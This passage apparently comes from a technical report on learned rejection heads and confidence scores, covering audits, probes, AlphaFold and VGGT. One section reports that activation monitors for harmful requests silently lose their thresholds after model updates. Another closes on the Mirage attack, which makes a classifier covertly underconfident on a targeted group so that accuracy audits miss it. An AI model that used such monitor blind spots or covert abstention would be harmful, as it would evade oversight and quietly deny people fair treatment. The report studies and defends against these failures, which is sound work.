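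Other baselines can also remove most of the advantage. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than features of the prompt, a gain within the variation between test splits. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations early in the reasoning add little to predictions across questions once the baseline includes question difficulty. But these activations still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which no measure of question difficulty can do.

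The size of a probe's advantage also depends on how the model's own choice is measured. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 multiple-choice science questions to compute the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong options. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, choosing the option furthest along this direction gave 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when options were scored by the probability of their text. That probability depends partly on wording, so the gain doesn't show that the activations contain more information than the model could express if asked in another way.

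The science direction didn't carry over well to every kind of question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of three small models by 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with 38 to 45 for directions fitted to TruthfulQA itself. On a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, it lowered their accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the science direction on answers the model had written, rather than on given options, by using it to pick the best of five answers to trivia questions. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although perfect selection would have reached 46.7%. They attribute this result to the change of format from short options to full sentences. If they are right, a probe can lose its ability to rank answers even when the questions are still factual.

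Overall accuracy can also hide a lot of disagreement. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and a probe on its activations that is right 75% of the time. If the questions have only two possible answers, the two could disagree on anywhere from 5% to 55% of them. At 55%, the probe would be right on 30% of the questions where the model is wrong, and wrong on 25% where the model is right. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the activations contain the truth in an extra 5% of cases.

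### Which wrong answers get through

The trivia probes hint at which errors a probe misses. For Mistral 7B, one of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Answers about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein were among the highest-scoring correct ones. The probe may mostly detect whether the model has learned a lot about a person, which is a good but imperfect guide to correctness.

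Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not whether the answer is true. They found that the activations for one kind of false answer largely overlap those for true answers, so standard detection fails on it. Activations for another kind form distinct clusters, which makes those answers easy to detect.

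*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied the errors of two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics. It classified the errors by restarting the model partway through its failed attempts and checking whether it could still reach the right answer. The probe, a small transformer that reads activations throughout the reasoning, predicted the final result with an AUC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Adding the probe's score to those features raised AUC by about 0.04, so the probe added information that the features lacked. The paper didn't compare the probe with the model's own confidence on this task.

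For the larger model, the share of errors that the probe rated at least 50% likely to be correct depended on the type of failure:

| Type of failed attempt | Errors the probe missed |
|---|---|
| The model had almost no chance from the start | 80% |
| One step ended its chances | 81% |
| It could still have recovered throughout | 47% |

The probe was well calibrated overall, which is possible because most attempts were correct. But it was best at detecting errors that another attempt might have fixed anyway.

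A second probe, trained on the same activations but with a different training design, reversed part of this pattern. When an attempt ruined by one step was randomly paired with a recoverable one, the first probe scored the ruined attempt higher 76% of the time, and the second only 40%. The researchers changed the labels, weighting and training schedule together, so we don't know which change was responsible. Still, the training design affects which errors a system would accept.

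Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes on the smaller model to find the step that ruined an attempt. The probes came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always picked the point the same fraction of the way through the attempt. But the probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of the cases, and each was right about equally often in those, so the probe had learned something other than length. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points with one version of the training loss but gave no clear gain with the other.

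## The risk of adding learned components to a predictive system

Correctness probes and rejection heads are usually much smaller than the models they evaluate, but each has its own weights, training data and objective. A head can therefore be wrong on inputs that the classifier classifies correctly, and it can stop working even if the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

How much harm a bad rejection head does depends on what it replaces. If designers add a head to a frozen classifier that used to answer every input, the head can only withhold answers, so the number of wrong answers can't rise, but some of the withheld answers may be right. With 1,000 inputs and 90% accuracy, a head that rejects 200 inputs at random lowers the number of wrong answers from 100 to about 80, but also withholds about 180 right ones. If the head instead replaces a working threshold on softmax response, it can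 also let through errors that the threshold would have stopped. If the head and classifier are trained jointly, the head can also make the classifier itself worse.

### How a change in one model affects another

Software engineers divide a program into modules so that they can improve one without breaking the rest. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argue from experience at Google that learned models are harder to separate this way. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

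One risk of adding a learned component is a correction cascade. A team has a model for one problem, needs to solve a slightly different one, and trains a second model to correct the output of the first. The team then has to check every later change to the first model against the second. A rejection head that uses a classifier's internal features creates the same kind of dependency.

Improving one component can make the whole system worse, because a model trained on a miscalibrated signal learns to compensate for the signal's errors. Suppose a classifier is overconfident on blurred photographs, and a rejection head that takes its confidence as input learns to lower the scores of blurred photographs. If an update corrects the overconfidence and nobody retrains the head, the system penalises blur twice and rejects photographs it should classify.

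Sculley and colleagues also warn that inputs that contribute almost nothing still expose a system to new failures. By that standard, a rejection head that performs only as well as softmax response is a poor addition.

Their paper reports no experiments, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, measured the effect in a system for detecting cars and pedestrians. One model estimates distance from a pair of cameras, using the sideways shift of each point between the two images. Separate detectors then use these estimates. Changing the distance model's training loss lowered its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors on the better estimates and measured their average precision, where higher is better:

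| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The new distance model was better on nearby points but worse on distant ones, and most of the cars were far away. The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the estimates had improved. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes the new model had made noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new model raised Point-RCNN's precision from 30.5 to 34.2.

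Retraining the dependent model isn't always enough. A rejection head may have this problem too, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes for the retrained head to learn from.

### Updating the classifier but not the head

The two-activation probe from the last section shows what happens when nobody retrains the head. It had weights (3, 4) and a midpoint of (2.5, 1). Right answers had average activations of (4, 3), which gives a score of 2.5, and wrong answers had average activations of (1, −1), which gives a score of −2.5.

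If an update lowers both activations by 1 on every input, the average scores become 1.1 for right answers and −3.9 for wrong ones. The inputs keep the same ranking, but fewer pass the old threshold. If the update instead reverses the sign of the second activation, right answers average −2.3 and wrong ones −0.9, so the head scores wrong answers higher on average. The network may still be just as accurate, because training adjusts its layers to work together. Softmax response uses those same layers, but the frozen head still applies weights fitted to the old activations.

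Most measurements of this effect come from activation monitors, which are probes that flag things such as harmful requests and private data. They usually classify the request rather than the model's answer, but they depend on a network's activations just as a correctness probe does.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained monitors on two language models, then updated the models and tested the unchanged monitors. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning an already quantised model did so in 54%. The 2,520 cases are far from independent because they share models and data, but Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found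 the same contrast between fine-tuning and quantisation.

The type of monitor mattered too. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for monitors of private data and in 8% for monitors of refusals. A modest fall in AUC can accompany a larger practical loss. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUC was 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

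#### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later public release. They ran 18 tests, in two sets of nine. In the first set, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight tests. In the second, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

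The share rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, the update from a Mistral base model to its instruction-tuned version. The next version of the instruction-tuned model caused the opposite failure. The probe flagged 73.8% of harmful prompts before that update and only 36.5% after it, although its AUC barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973. A team that checked only AUC would have missed both failures.

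The same kind of shift would change a rejection head's coverage. A head set to accept 80% of inputs might accept 95% or 40% after an update, even if it still ranked them well. Softmax response has this weakness too, since an update can raise or lower the classifier's confidence overall. Threshold drift is therefore a poor reason to prefer softmax response. A better reason is that the head may no longer fit the classifier's features after an update.

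Threshold drift is also easy to repair. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, which brought the average flag rate in the first set of tests back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) makes such a reset part of every release. Each new security detector gets its own conversion to a fixed scale, on which one harmless input in 1,000 scores 0.5 or higher, so other software can keep its thresholds. In a test on card fraud, false-alarm rates were within 2.3% (relative) of their targets, which ranged from 10% down to 0.1%. However, that test used one detector and one split of the data, not a series of releases.

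Berlin also gives a rule for sample size. Estimating a rate p to within a relative error r takes about 4/(r² × p) examples. Checking that a head declines 20% of inputs, give or take 2 points, takes about 2,000 inputs, which don't need labels. Checking a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes about 64,000 harmless inputs.

#### When the ranking fails too

If the ranking has also deteriorated, a new threshold won't restore it. Duan instead ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient, since a repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or raised AUC above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that mapped activations can preserve the ranking and still leave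 the false-alarm rate far from its target, so the threshold may also need resetting.

Continued training can ruin a probe quickly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases tested. But repair may have limits. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model was trained further on programming tasks. A probe refitted at each stage also fell, to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half the loss.

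None of these experiments shows how often companies leave a probe unchanged after updating a model. Shire and Kim assume that this happens and make no claim about any deployed system.

### Confidence in protein structures

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is probably the best-measured case of a learned confidence output in everyday use. It outputs coordinates, so it has no classes from which to take a softmax response.

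A separate confidence head gives each amino acid a score called pLDDT. *Fold or flop* explains that the head learns from experimentally determined structures to estimate how closely the predicted distances between nearby atoms match the real ones. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that the score is well calibrated on 10,215 recent protein chains kept out of training.

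Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with crystal structures. They laid each predicted protein over the experimental one and measured how far apart the matching atoms were, in ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre):

| pLDDT | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
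| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

pLDDT clearly separates good predictions from bad ones, but one amino acid in ten in the top confidence band is still more than 2 Å out of place. Not all of these are errors by the head, because pLDDT estimates local accuracy, and a well-predicted region can end up in the wrong place if the protein bends differently somewhere else. When Terwilliger and colleagues removed such large-scale distortions, the typical difference between a whole prediction and its crystal structure fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. Even between two crystals of the same protein, matching atoms differed by a median of 0.3 Å.

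The distinction matters more in drug research, where newer models predict how a small molecule, called a ligand, attaches to a protein, and users need the right score to judge whether the ligand is in the right place. In *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, pLDDT for the protein had almost no correlation with the error in the ligand's position (−0.04), while pLDDT for the ligand's own atoms had a correlation of −0.67. Scores for the contact between the two molecules had no meaningful correlation with that error, though the benchmark compared only predictions that were close to correct. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) similarly found that AlphaFold 3 was no better at predicting how mutations deform a protein when the analysis kept only structures with a pLDDT of at least 90.

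Other studies found that scores for the ligand or for the contact can be useful, though how useful depends on the target:

- For ligands of the viral protein Mac1, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that AlphaFold 3's ligand pLDDT separated right from wrong positions with an AUC of 0.756.
- For a large family of drug targets called GPCRs, *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* found that more than 75% of predictions were right when the interface score, ipTM, was above 0.95. Up to a quarter of the most confident predictions were therefore wrong.
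- For antibodies bound to their targets, *Beyond AlphaFold 3* found correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 between ipTM and accuracy across five models.

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* tested four models on 2,600 complexes and found that accuracy fell as the complexes became less like the training data. This drop does more harm when confidence doesn't fall as fast, which sometimes happens. In *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes*, AlphaFold 3 gave some wrong predictions an ipTM confidence score above 0.8.

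Some viral proteins have one shape before the virus fuses with a cell and another afterwards. *Prediction of pre- and postfusion conformations of class I fusion proteins* reports that a version of AlphaFold2 mostly predicted the first shape, with high confidence, and suggests that this is because the training set consisted mostly of proteins in that shape. If so, the head that estimates confidence would be a poor safeguard against the predictor's bias, because both learned from the same unbalanced data.

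### Two learned scores for one 3D model

VGGT is a network that reconstructs a scene in three dimensions from photographs. It predicts the position and direction of each camera and the distance to every visible point. It also has a learned confidence output for the points, but not for the cameras.

Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, asked whether that confidence reveals wrong camera predictions. They used 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate, in which people had marked matching points. They counted a prediction as a failure if it misaligned the marked points by a median of more than 50 pixels, about 5% of the image's width. VGGT failed on 34.9% of the pairs.

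They then froze VGGT and fitted a correctness probe, a logistic regression on its internal features, and always tested it on kinds of scene that the probe hadn't seen. The last two rows below use the same probe on other collections without refitting:

| Test | VGGT's confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all difficult pairs | 0.797 | 0.935 |
| AUC, the half with the highest VGGT confidence | 0.699 | 0.900 |
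| Failures among accepted pairs at 50% coverage | 12.4% | 3.8% |
| AURC | 0.154 | 0.096 |
| AUC, wrong camera rotation, landmark photographs | 0.906 | 0.975 |
| AUC, wrong camera pose, indoor photographs | 0.636 | 0.442 |

The second row shows that VGGT's confidence is a weak predictor of failure once it is high. That comparison puts VGGT's confidence at a disadvantage, however, because selecting pairs by a score removes much of the variation needed to rank them by that score. The third row is fairer because each score is used to select its own half of the pairs. Of the about 450 pairs accepted by each score, roughly 56 were failures under VGGT's confidence and 17 under the probe.

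Both scores are learned, so the difference between them can't come just from adding parameters. VGGT's confidence score learned to reflect how hard each point was to place, but a network can place points precisely within each photograph and still get the relation between the two cameras wrong. The probe learned from about 300 labelled failures of the kind it had to detect. The labels alone don't explain its success, because a classifier trained with the same labels on everything VGGT outputs reached an AUC of only 0.777.

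The useful information appears partway through the network, in the layers that combine the two photographs. Probes on the layers that process each photograph separately never exceeded an AUC of 0.652. In the combining layers, AUC rose from 0.69 after the eleventh block to 0.93 after the fifteenth. A second reconstruction model, π³, gave similar results, with an AUC of 0.622 for its own confidence and 0.917 for a probe.

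The indoor photographs expose a blind spot in the probe. Almost all the failures there came from two cameras close together, where VGGT misjudged the direction from one to the other. This kind of failure was rare in the probe's training data, and its AUC of 0.442 is worse than chance. A new probe fitted to indoor photographs reached 0.910, so the features did contain the necessary information. (The landmark result is also less certain than it looks, since it rests on only 22 failures.)

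A better score doesn't always make a better system either. Srinivasan and Nordström used the probe to discard doubtful pairs before combining many landmark photographs into one reconstruction. This reduced the average rotation error from 0.70° to 0.66°, but discarding pairs by VGGT's own confidence reduced it to 0.67°. The method for combining photographs already tolerated a few bad pairs, so removing them helped little.

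### When a separate component is worth having

AlphaFold and VGGT both predict continuous quantities, a task known as regression. This gives no class probabilities, so a designer can't use softmax response instead of a learned score. The choice is often between a learned score and no score or, with VGGT, between a score trained on the right kind of failure and one trained on something else. The arguments against replacing softmax response with a learned head are therefore much weaker here.

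A separate component is also easier to change. When the VGGT probe failed indoors, fitting a new one required labelled indoor pairs and a logistic regression, but no change to VGGT. Retraining the main model may be impossible. Wu and colleagues point out in *Fixes That Fail* that the model may belong to a cloud provider, and that even a team that owns a very large model may be unable to retrain it as often as the smaller models that depend on it.

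When two teams update their models separately, one can forget to update its model after the other changes. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the signal that other models use, and replacing it only after testing the new version with those models. For a rejection head, this would mean keeping the old classifier running until the new one has its own head and threshold. The old version becomes outdated in the meantime, and maintaining several versions costs money. They also suggest building the correction into the main model, which removes the dependency but also the convenience of changing one part alone.

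Designers can also test a separate score before they rely on it. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests probes that predict when a robot will fail at a task. A calibration procedure searches for a threshold that meets chosen targets for false alarms and early detection, and returns none if the probe can't meet them. For most of the targets tried, it returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, which showed before deployment that those probes weren't good enough. The procedure's statistical guarantee covers only tasks like those in the calibration data, so designers have to measure the false-alarm and detection rates again on new tasks.

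## How to detect a failing rejection head

We can audit a rejection head with a few hundred labels and without retraining anything. The audit needs inputs that nobody used to train or tune the classifier or the head:

1. Record the class logits and the head's output for every input.
2. Compute softmax response at 64-bit precision from the class logits alone, leaving out any abstention logit.
3. Choose the coverage at which the system will run. Accept that share of the inputs by the head's output, then the same share by softmax response, breaking ties at random.
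4. Sort the inputs into the four cells and label the ones on which the two scores disagree.
5. Compare the error rates of the head-only and softmax-only inputs.

If the head-only inputs have the higher error rate, the head is raising selective risk at this coverage.

Comparing the rejection head with the classifier's confidence at a fixed coverage only requires labels for the inputs that one accepts and the other rejects, because an error that both accept counts equally against both. Comparing scores over all coverages takes far more labels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* compared three ready-made scores on 10,000 images to find the one with the lowest AUGRC. This took 68% to 91% of the labels, even with a procedure that stopped as soon as the remaining labels couldn't change the winner.

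This swap test can't reveal damage that joint training did to the classifier, since it applies both scores to the same predictions. One can check for such damage by training an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and comparing the two models' selective risk at the same coverage.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

In the example from the first section, the classifier made 18 errors on the 60 head-only inputs and 6 on the 60 softmax-only inputs. The error rates are 30% and 10%, a difference of 20 percentage points. For two cells of n inputs with error rates h and s, the standard error of the difference is

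**√[(h(1 − h) + s(1 − s)) / n]**

The standard error of the difference is √[(0.21 + 0.09)/60] = 0.071, or about 7 points. The difference is almost three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 34 points. Multiplying by d/c, which is 0.075 in this example, gives an increase in selective risk of between 0.5 and 2.5 points. The head is very probably worse, but 120 labels are too few to estimate precisely how much worse.

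Estimating each score's selective risk separately would be less precise. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a bound: with n accepted inputs, the probability that the measured risk is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). With 800 accepted inputs, the bound guarantees only that the measured risk is within 4.8 points of the true risk at 95% confidence, which is too wide a margin to confirm the 1.5-point difference in the example. The estimate becomes unstable at very low coverage. With 100 accepted inputs, the margin is 13.6 points.

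Detecting a smaller difference takes more data. If the error rates were 15% and 10%, each cell would need about 350 inputs before the difference reached twice its standard error. If 6% of inputs fell in each cell, getting that many would require running the classifier on about 5,800 inputs and labelling 700 of them.

The formula assumes independent inputs. Predictions on ten scans of one patient tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than predictions on one scan from each of ten patients. An auditor can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole patients and recalculating the difference each time. The result applies only to the head tested, because training the same design again may produce a head that fails on different inputs.

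### Does the head add anything to softmax response?

A head can lose the swap test and still contain useful information, as the blur detector in the theory section does. To find out whether a head does, we have to compare inputs with nearly the same softmax response. This requires labels for a random sample of all inputs, not only the disagreements.

Suppose we label 1,000 inputs and split them by softmax response and by whether the head's output is high or low:

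| Softmax response | High head output | Low head output |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 16 errors in 400 (4%) | 4 errors in 100 (4%) |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 20 errors in 100 (20%) | 40 errors in 200 (20%) |
| Below 0.80 | 8 errors in 20 (40%) | 72 errors in 180 (40%) |
| All inputs | 44 errors in 520 (8%) | 116 errors in 480 (24%) |

This head is just a noisy copy of softmax response. Within each band of softmax response, the classifier's error rate is the same whether the head's output is low or high. In the bottom row, the classifier is wrong three times as often on inputs with a low head output, but only because those inputs also tend to have a low softmax response.

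With real data, a reasonable start is to divide the inputs by softmax response into ten bands with equal numbers of inputs. Within each band, the error rate in the half with the higher head outputs is compared with the rate in the other half, and the ten differences are averaged. If the bands are too wide, softmax response still varies within them, and a head that merely tracks it will seem to add something. A real benefit should therefore persist with narrower bands. A logistic regression that predicts correctness from both scores needs no bands, but it assumes a particular form for the relationship.

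### Failures that an average hides

A head can tie with softmax response overall and still do serious harm in one group. In this invented case, the inputs come from two clinics:

| | Head-only errors | Softmax-only errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 2 in 40 (5%) | 10 in 40 (25%) |
| Clinic B | 10 in 20 (50%) | 2 in 20 (10%) |
| Both clinics | 12 in 60 (20%) | 12 in 60 (20%) |

The head is much better at clinic A and much worse at clinic B. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison for each class and each relevant subgroup, and report coverage for each. Feng and colleagues warn that a selective classifier may answer mostly for the easier classes, and that lowering coverage can widen the gap in recall between groups. Replacing the head with softmax response doesn't necessarily fix either problem.

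If we test 20 groups at a 5% significance level, we'd expect one significant difference by chance even if the two scores were equally good in every group. The Holm correction guards against this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. A difference that appears in only one small group, like clinic B, should be confirmed on new data.

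The audit also needs shifted data. Jaeger and colleagues recommend a range of shifts, including corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses and entirely new classes, because a method that works under one can fail under another. Each test is worth running twice, first with the original thresholds to measure what the deployed system would do, including any change in coverage, and then with thresholds reset to give equal coverage, to measure whether the head still ranks inputs well.

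### Metrics that mislead

Jaeger and colleagues point out that researchers who study how to detect a classifier's mistakes usually judge a score only by ranking measures such as AUC, which ignore how many mistakes the classifier makes. AURC accounts for that number but, as the benchmarks showed, heavily weights a few errors near the top of the ranking. To fix this, Traub, Bungert and colleagues proposed AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024).

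For a classifier with accuracy a, AUGRC equals

**(1 − AUC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²**

The last term is what a perfect ranking would leave, and the rest comes from ranking mistakes. Two invented systems show why AUC alone isn't enough:

| System | Accuracy | AUC | AUGRC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.90 | 14.0 |
| B | 95% | 0.85 | 8.4 |

System A has the better ranking, but system B lets through 40% fewer errors on average because its classifier makes half as many.

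In a swap test, accuracy is the same for both scores, so AUC and AUGRC always agree on which is better. AUC misleads when the classifiers differ, such as when comparing a SelectiveNet with an ordinary network. Subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking doesn't fully solve the problem. Traub and colleagues cite several studies in which the result still depended on the classifier's accuracy.

AURC can even be worse for a system that is more accurate and ranks its predictions better. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared a Deep Gamblers network, ranked by its abstention logit, with a dropout network ranked by entropy. The Deep Gamblers network was better in both respects but had the worse AURC. Much of the penalty came from four of its 446 errors, which were near the top of the ranking. The most confident errors of both systems were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so it makes sense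 to check the labels before treating a head's most confident errors as evidence that it is failing.

The choice of metric often matters. Among 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. A team that has already fixed its coverage should use selective risk at that coverage, because it doesn't need an average over all coverages.

### Rounding errors in softmax response

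Rounding may cause some of the disagreement between a head and softmax response. When one logit is far above the rest, the largest probability is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the gap between the logits exceeds roughly 8 at 16-bit precision, 17 at 32-bit and 37 at 64-bit. Two inputs with gaps of 18 and 30 therefore tie at 32-bit precision, although the classifier is far more confident about the second.

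Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on a Vision Transformer that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 98.8% accuracy:

| Precision | Softmax responses rounded to 1 | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92% | 7.6 |
| 32-bit | 82% | 3.5 |
| 64-bit | 2% | 0.95 |

At 32-bit precision, the usual default, 82% of the images tie for the highest softmax response. A system with 80% coverage would then accept only tied images, with no way to rank them. A rejection head could easily beat softmax response at 32 bits and still be worse than the 64-bit version.

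Rounding in the softmax mainly affects very confident classifiers. For a convolutional network on the same images, going from 32-bit to 64-bit precision changed AURC only from 5.620 to 5.617. An auditor can check for rounding by counting how many softmax responses equal exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit precision before the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first. A selection head that ends in a sigmoid can also round to 1, so it is worth checking in the same way.

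### Monitoring a head without labels

Once the system is running, correct labels may arrive late or never. A bank, for example, may learn only weeks later that a payment was fraudulent. In the meantime, it can keep both thresholds fixed and track each score's coverage and how often the two scores disagree.

In the running example, the scores disagree on 12% of inputs. In a batch of 1,000, that share has a standard error of about 1 point, so a reading of 16% would be a clear warning. Coverage helps to interpret the change. If the head's coverage jumps from 80% to 90% while softmax response's coverage stays the same, the head's threshold may no longer fit its outputs. If disagreement rises while both coverages stay at 80%, the two scores rank the inputs less similarly than before.

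In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a classifier whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. For each batch of held-out data, they record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main prediction. In deployment, an alarm goes off if the rate for a new batch exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded rates, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% when nothing has changed. The same rule could set an alarm for disagreement between a rejection head and softmax response, although they didn't test that.

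A rise in disagreement doesn't show which score is wrong, or whether selective risk has changed. The next step is to label a random sample from each disagreement cell and compare the error rates as before.

#### When both scores are wrong together

Disagreement can't reveal errors that both scores accept. Suppose the "both accept" cell still has 740 inputs, but its errors rise from 20 to 120. Coverage stays at 80% and disagreement at 12%, but selective risk with the head rises from 4.75% to 17.25%. A team should therefore also label some inputs that both scores accept. A random sample of 100 from that cell would contain about 3 errors before the change and 16 after.

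Some changes are impossible to detect without labels. Both scores depend only on the input, so if the inputs look the same but their correct labels have changed, neither coverage nor disagreement will change. Fraudsters create this situation when they learn to imitate honest customers' payments. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated such changes on about 590,000 transactions. A combination of label-free indicators detected input changes in every test but missed label changes when the inputs stayed the same.

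Training another model to estimate errors doesn't solve this problem. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses such an estimator in place of the true errors, but the estimator is also learned and can fail under the shift it is supposed to detect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead combines a small set of true labels with many synthetic ones, and limits the rate of false alarms without assumptions about the data.

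Even good monitoring can be too slow to protect the first users affected. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), which tests guarantees for selective prediction, monitoring detected a small change in the relation between inputs and labels only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

### What to do about a failing head

The simplest fix is to discard the head and use softmax response instead. Feng and colleagues point out that this works on a system already in use, with no retraining and almost no extra computation. The team running the system keeps the jointly trained classifier, which may be better than an ordinary one, and sets a new threshold on validation data, keeping the same coverage if desired.

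The team could also keep both scores and answer only when both accept, or when either does. In the running example, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Inputs answered | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head alone | 800 | 38 | 4.75% |
| Softmax response alone | 800 | 26 | 3.25% |
| Both must accept | 740 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Either may accept | 860 | 44 | 5.1% |

Requiring both to accept an input gives the lowest risk but answers the fewest inputs. Compared with softmax response alone, it prevents 6 errors by withholding 60 answers, 54 of which were right. A fair test compares any combined rule with softmax response at the same coverage, because raising the softmax threshold might prevent more errors. If the 60 least confident inputs that softmax response accepts include 10 errors, rejecting those instead would leave 16 errors among 740 answers, or 2.2%.

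If the head predicts correctness within narrow bands of softmax response, a fitted combination of the two scores may outperform either one without reducing coverage. The combination needs separate labelled data for fitting and its own audit, including under distribution shift. If the head doesn't predict correctness within those bands, there is little reason to keep it.

Auditing each system separately is better than always trusting the same kind of score. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* compared a classifier's own confidence with a learned loss predictor in 54 tests on tabular data. The classifier's confidence had the lower (better) AUGRC in 35 tests and the loss predictor in 17, with two ties. Average AUGRC times 1,000 was 47.1 for confidence and 52.5 for the loss predictor, but choosing the winner in each test lowered it to 43.8. The 43.8 is somewhat optimistic because the same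 data were used to choose the winner and to measure its AUGRC.

When the data have shifted, restoring accuracy can reduce coverage much more than changing the score does. *Available Guardrails* reports a test in which only 75.3% of accepted answers were right when 30% of the traffic was requests the system couldn't handle. Reweighting the data to match the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. After a moderate change in the relation between inputs and labels, recalibrating with fresh labels roughly halved coverage. After a change twice as large, the recalibrated system declined every request.

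### Abstaining on purpose

Sometimes a system declines inputs it could handle because its owner wants it to. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender lowers its model's confidence for that group, so the system sends them to a slow review process as "uncertain" cases.

Rabanser and colleagues show that it is easy to train a classifier to be underconfident on chosen inputs. Their attack, Mirage, continues training the classifier with the ordinary loss on most inputs, but on the targeted ones it trains the classifier to give every class nearly the same probability, with a small advantage ε for the correct one. With 20 classes and ε = 0.15, the correct class gets about 0.19 and each of the others about 0.04. The classifier still gives the right answer, but its softmax response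 is low enough for the system to decline.

One test of the attack targeted only willow trees in a classifier that sorts CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups. Accuracy on willows was 92.0% before the attack and 92.2% after it, so an accuracy audit would not have detected it. A calibration check did, because accuracy exceeded confidence by 58 percentage points among predictions near the targeted confidence level. On census records, where the classifier predicts whether a person's income is high, the gap was only 9 points.

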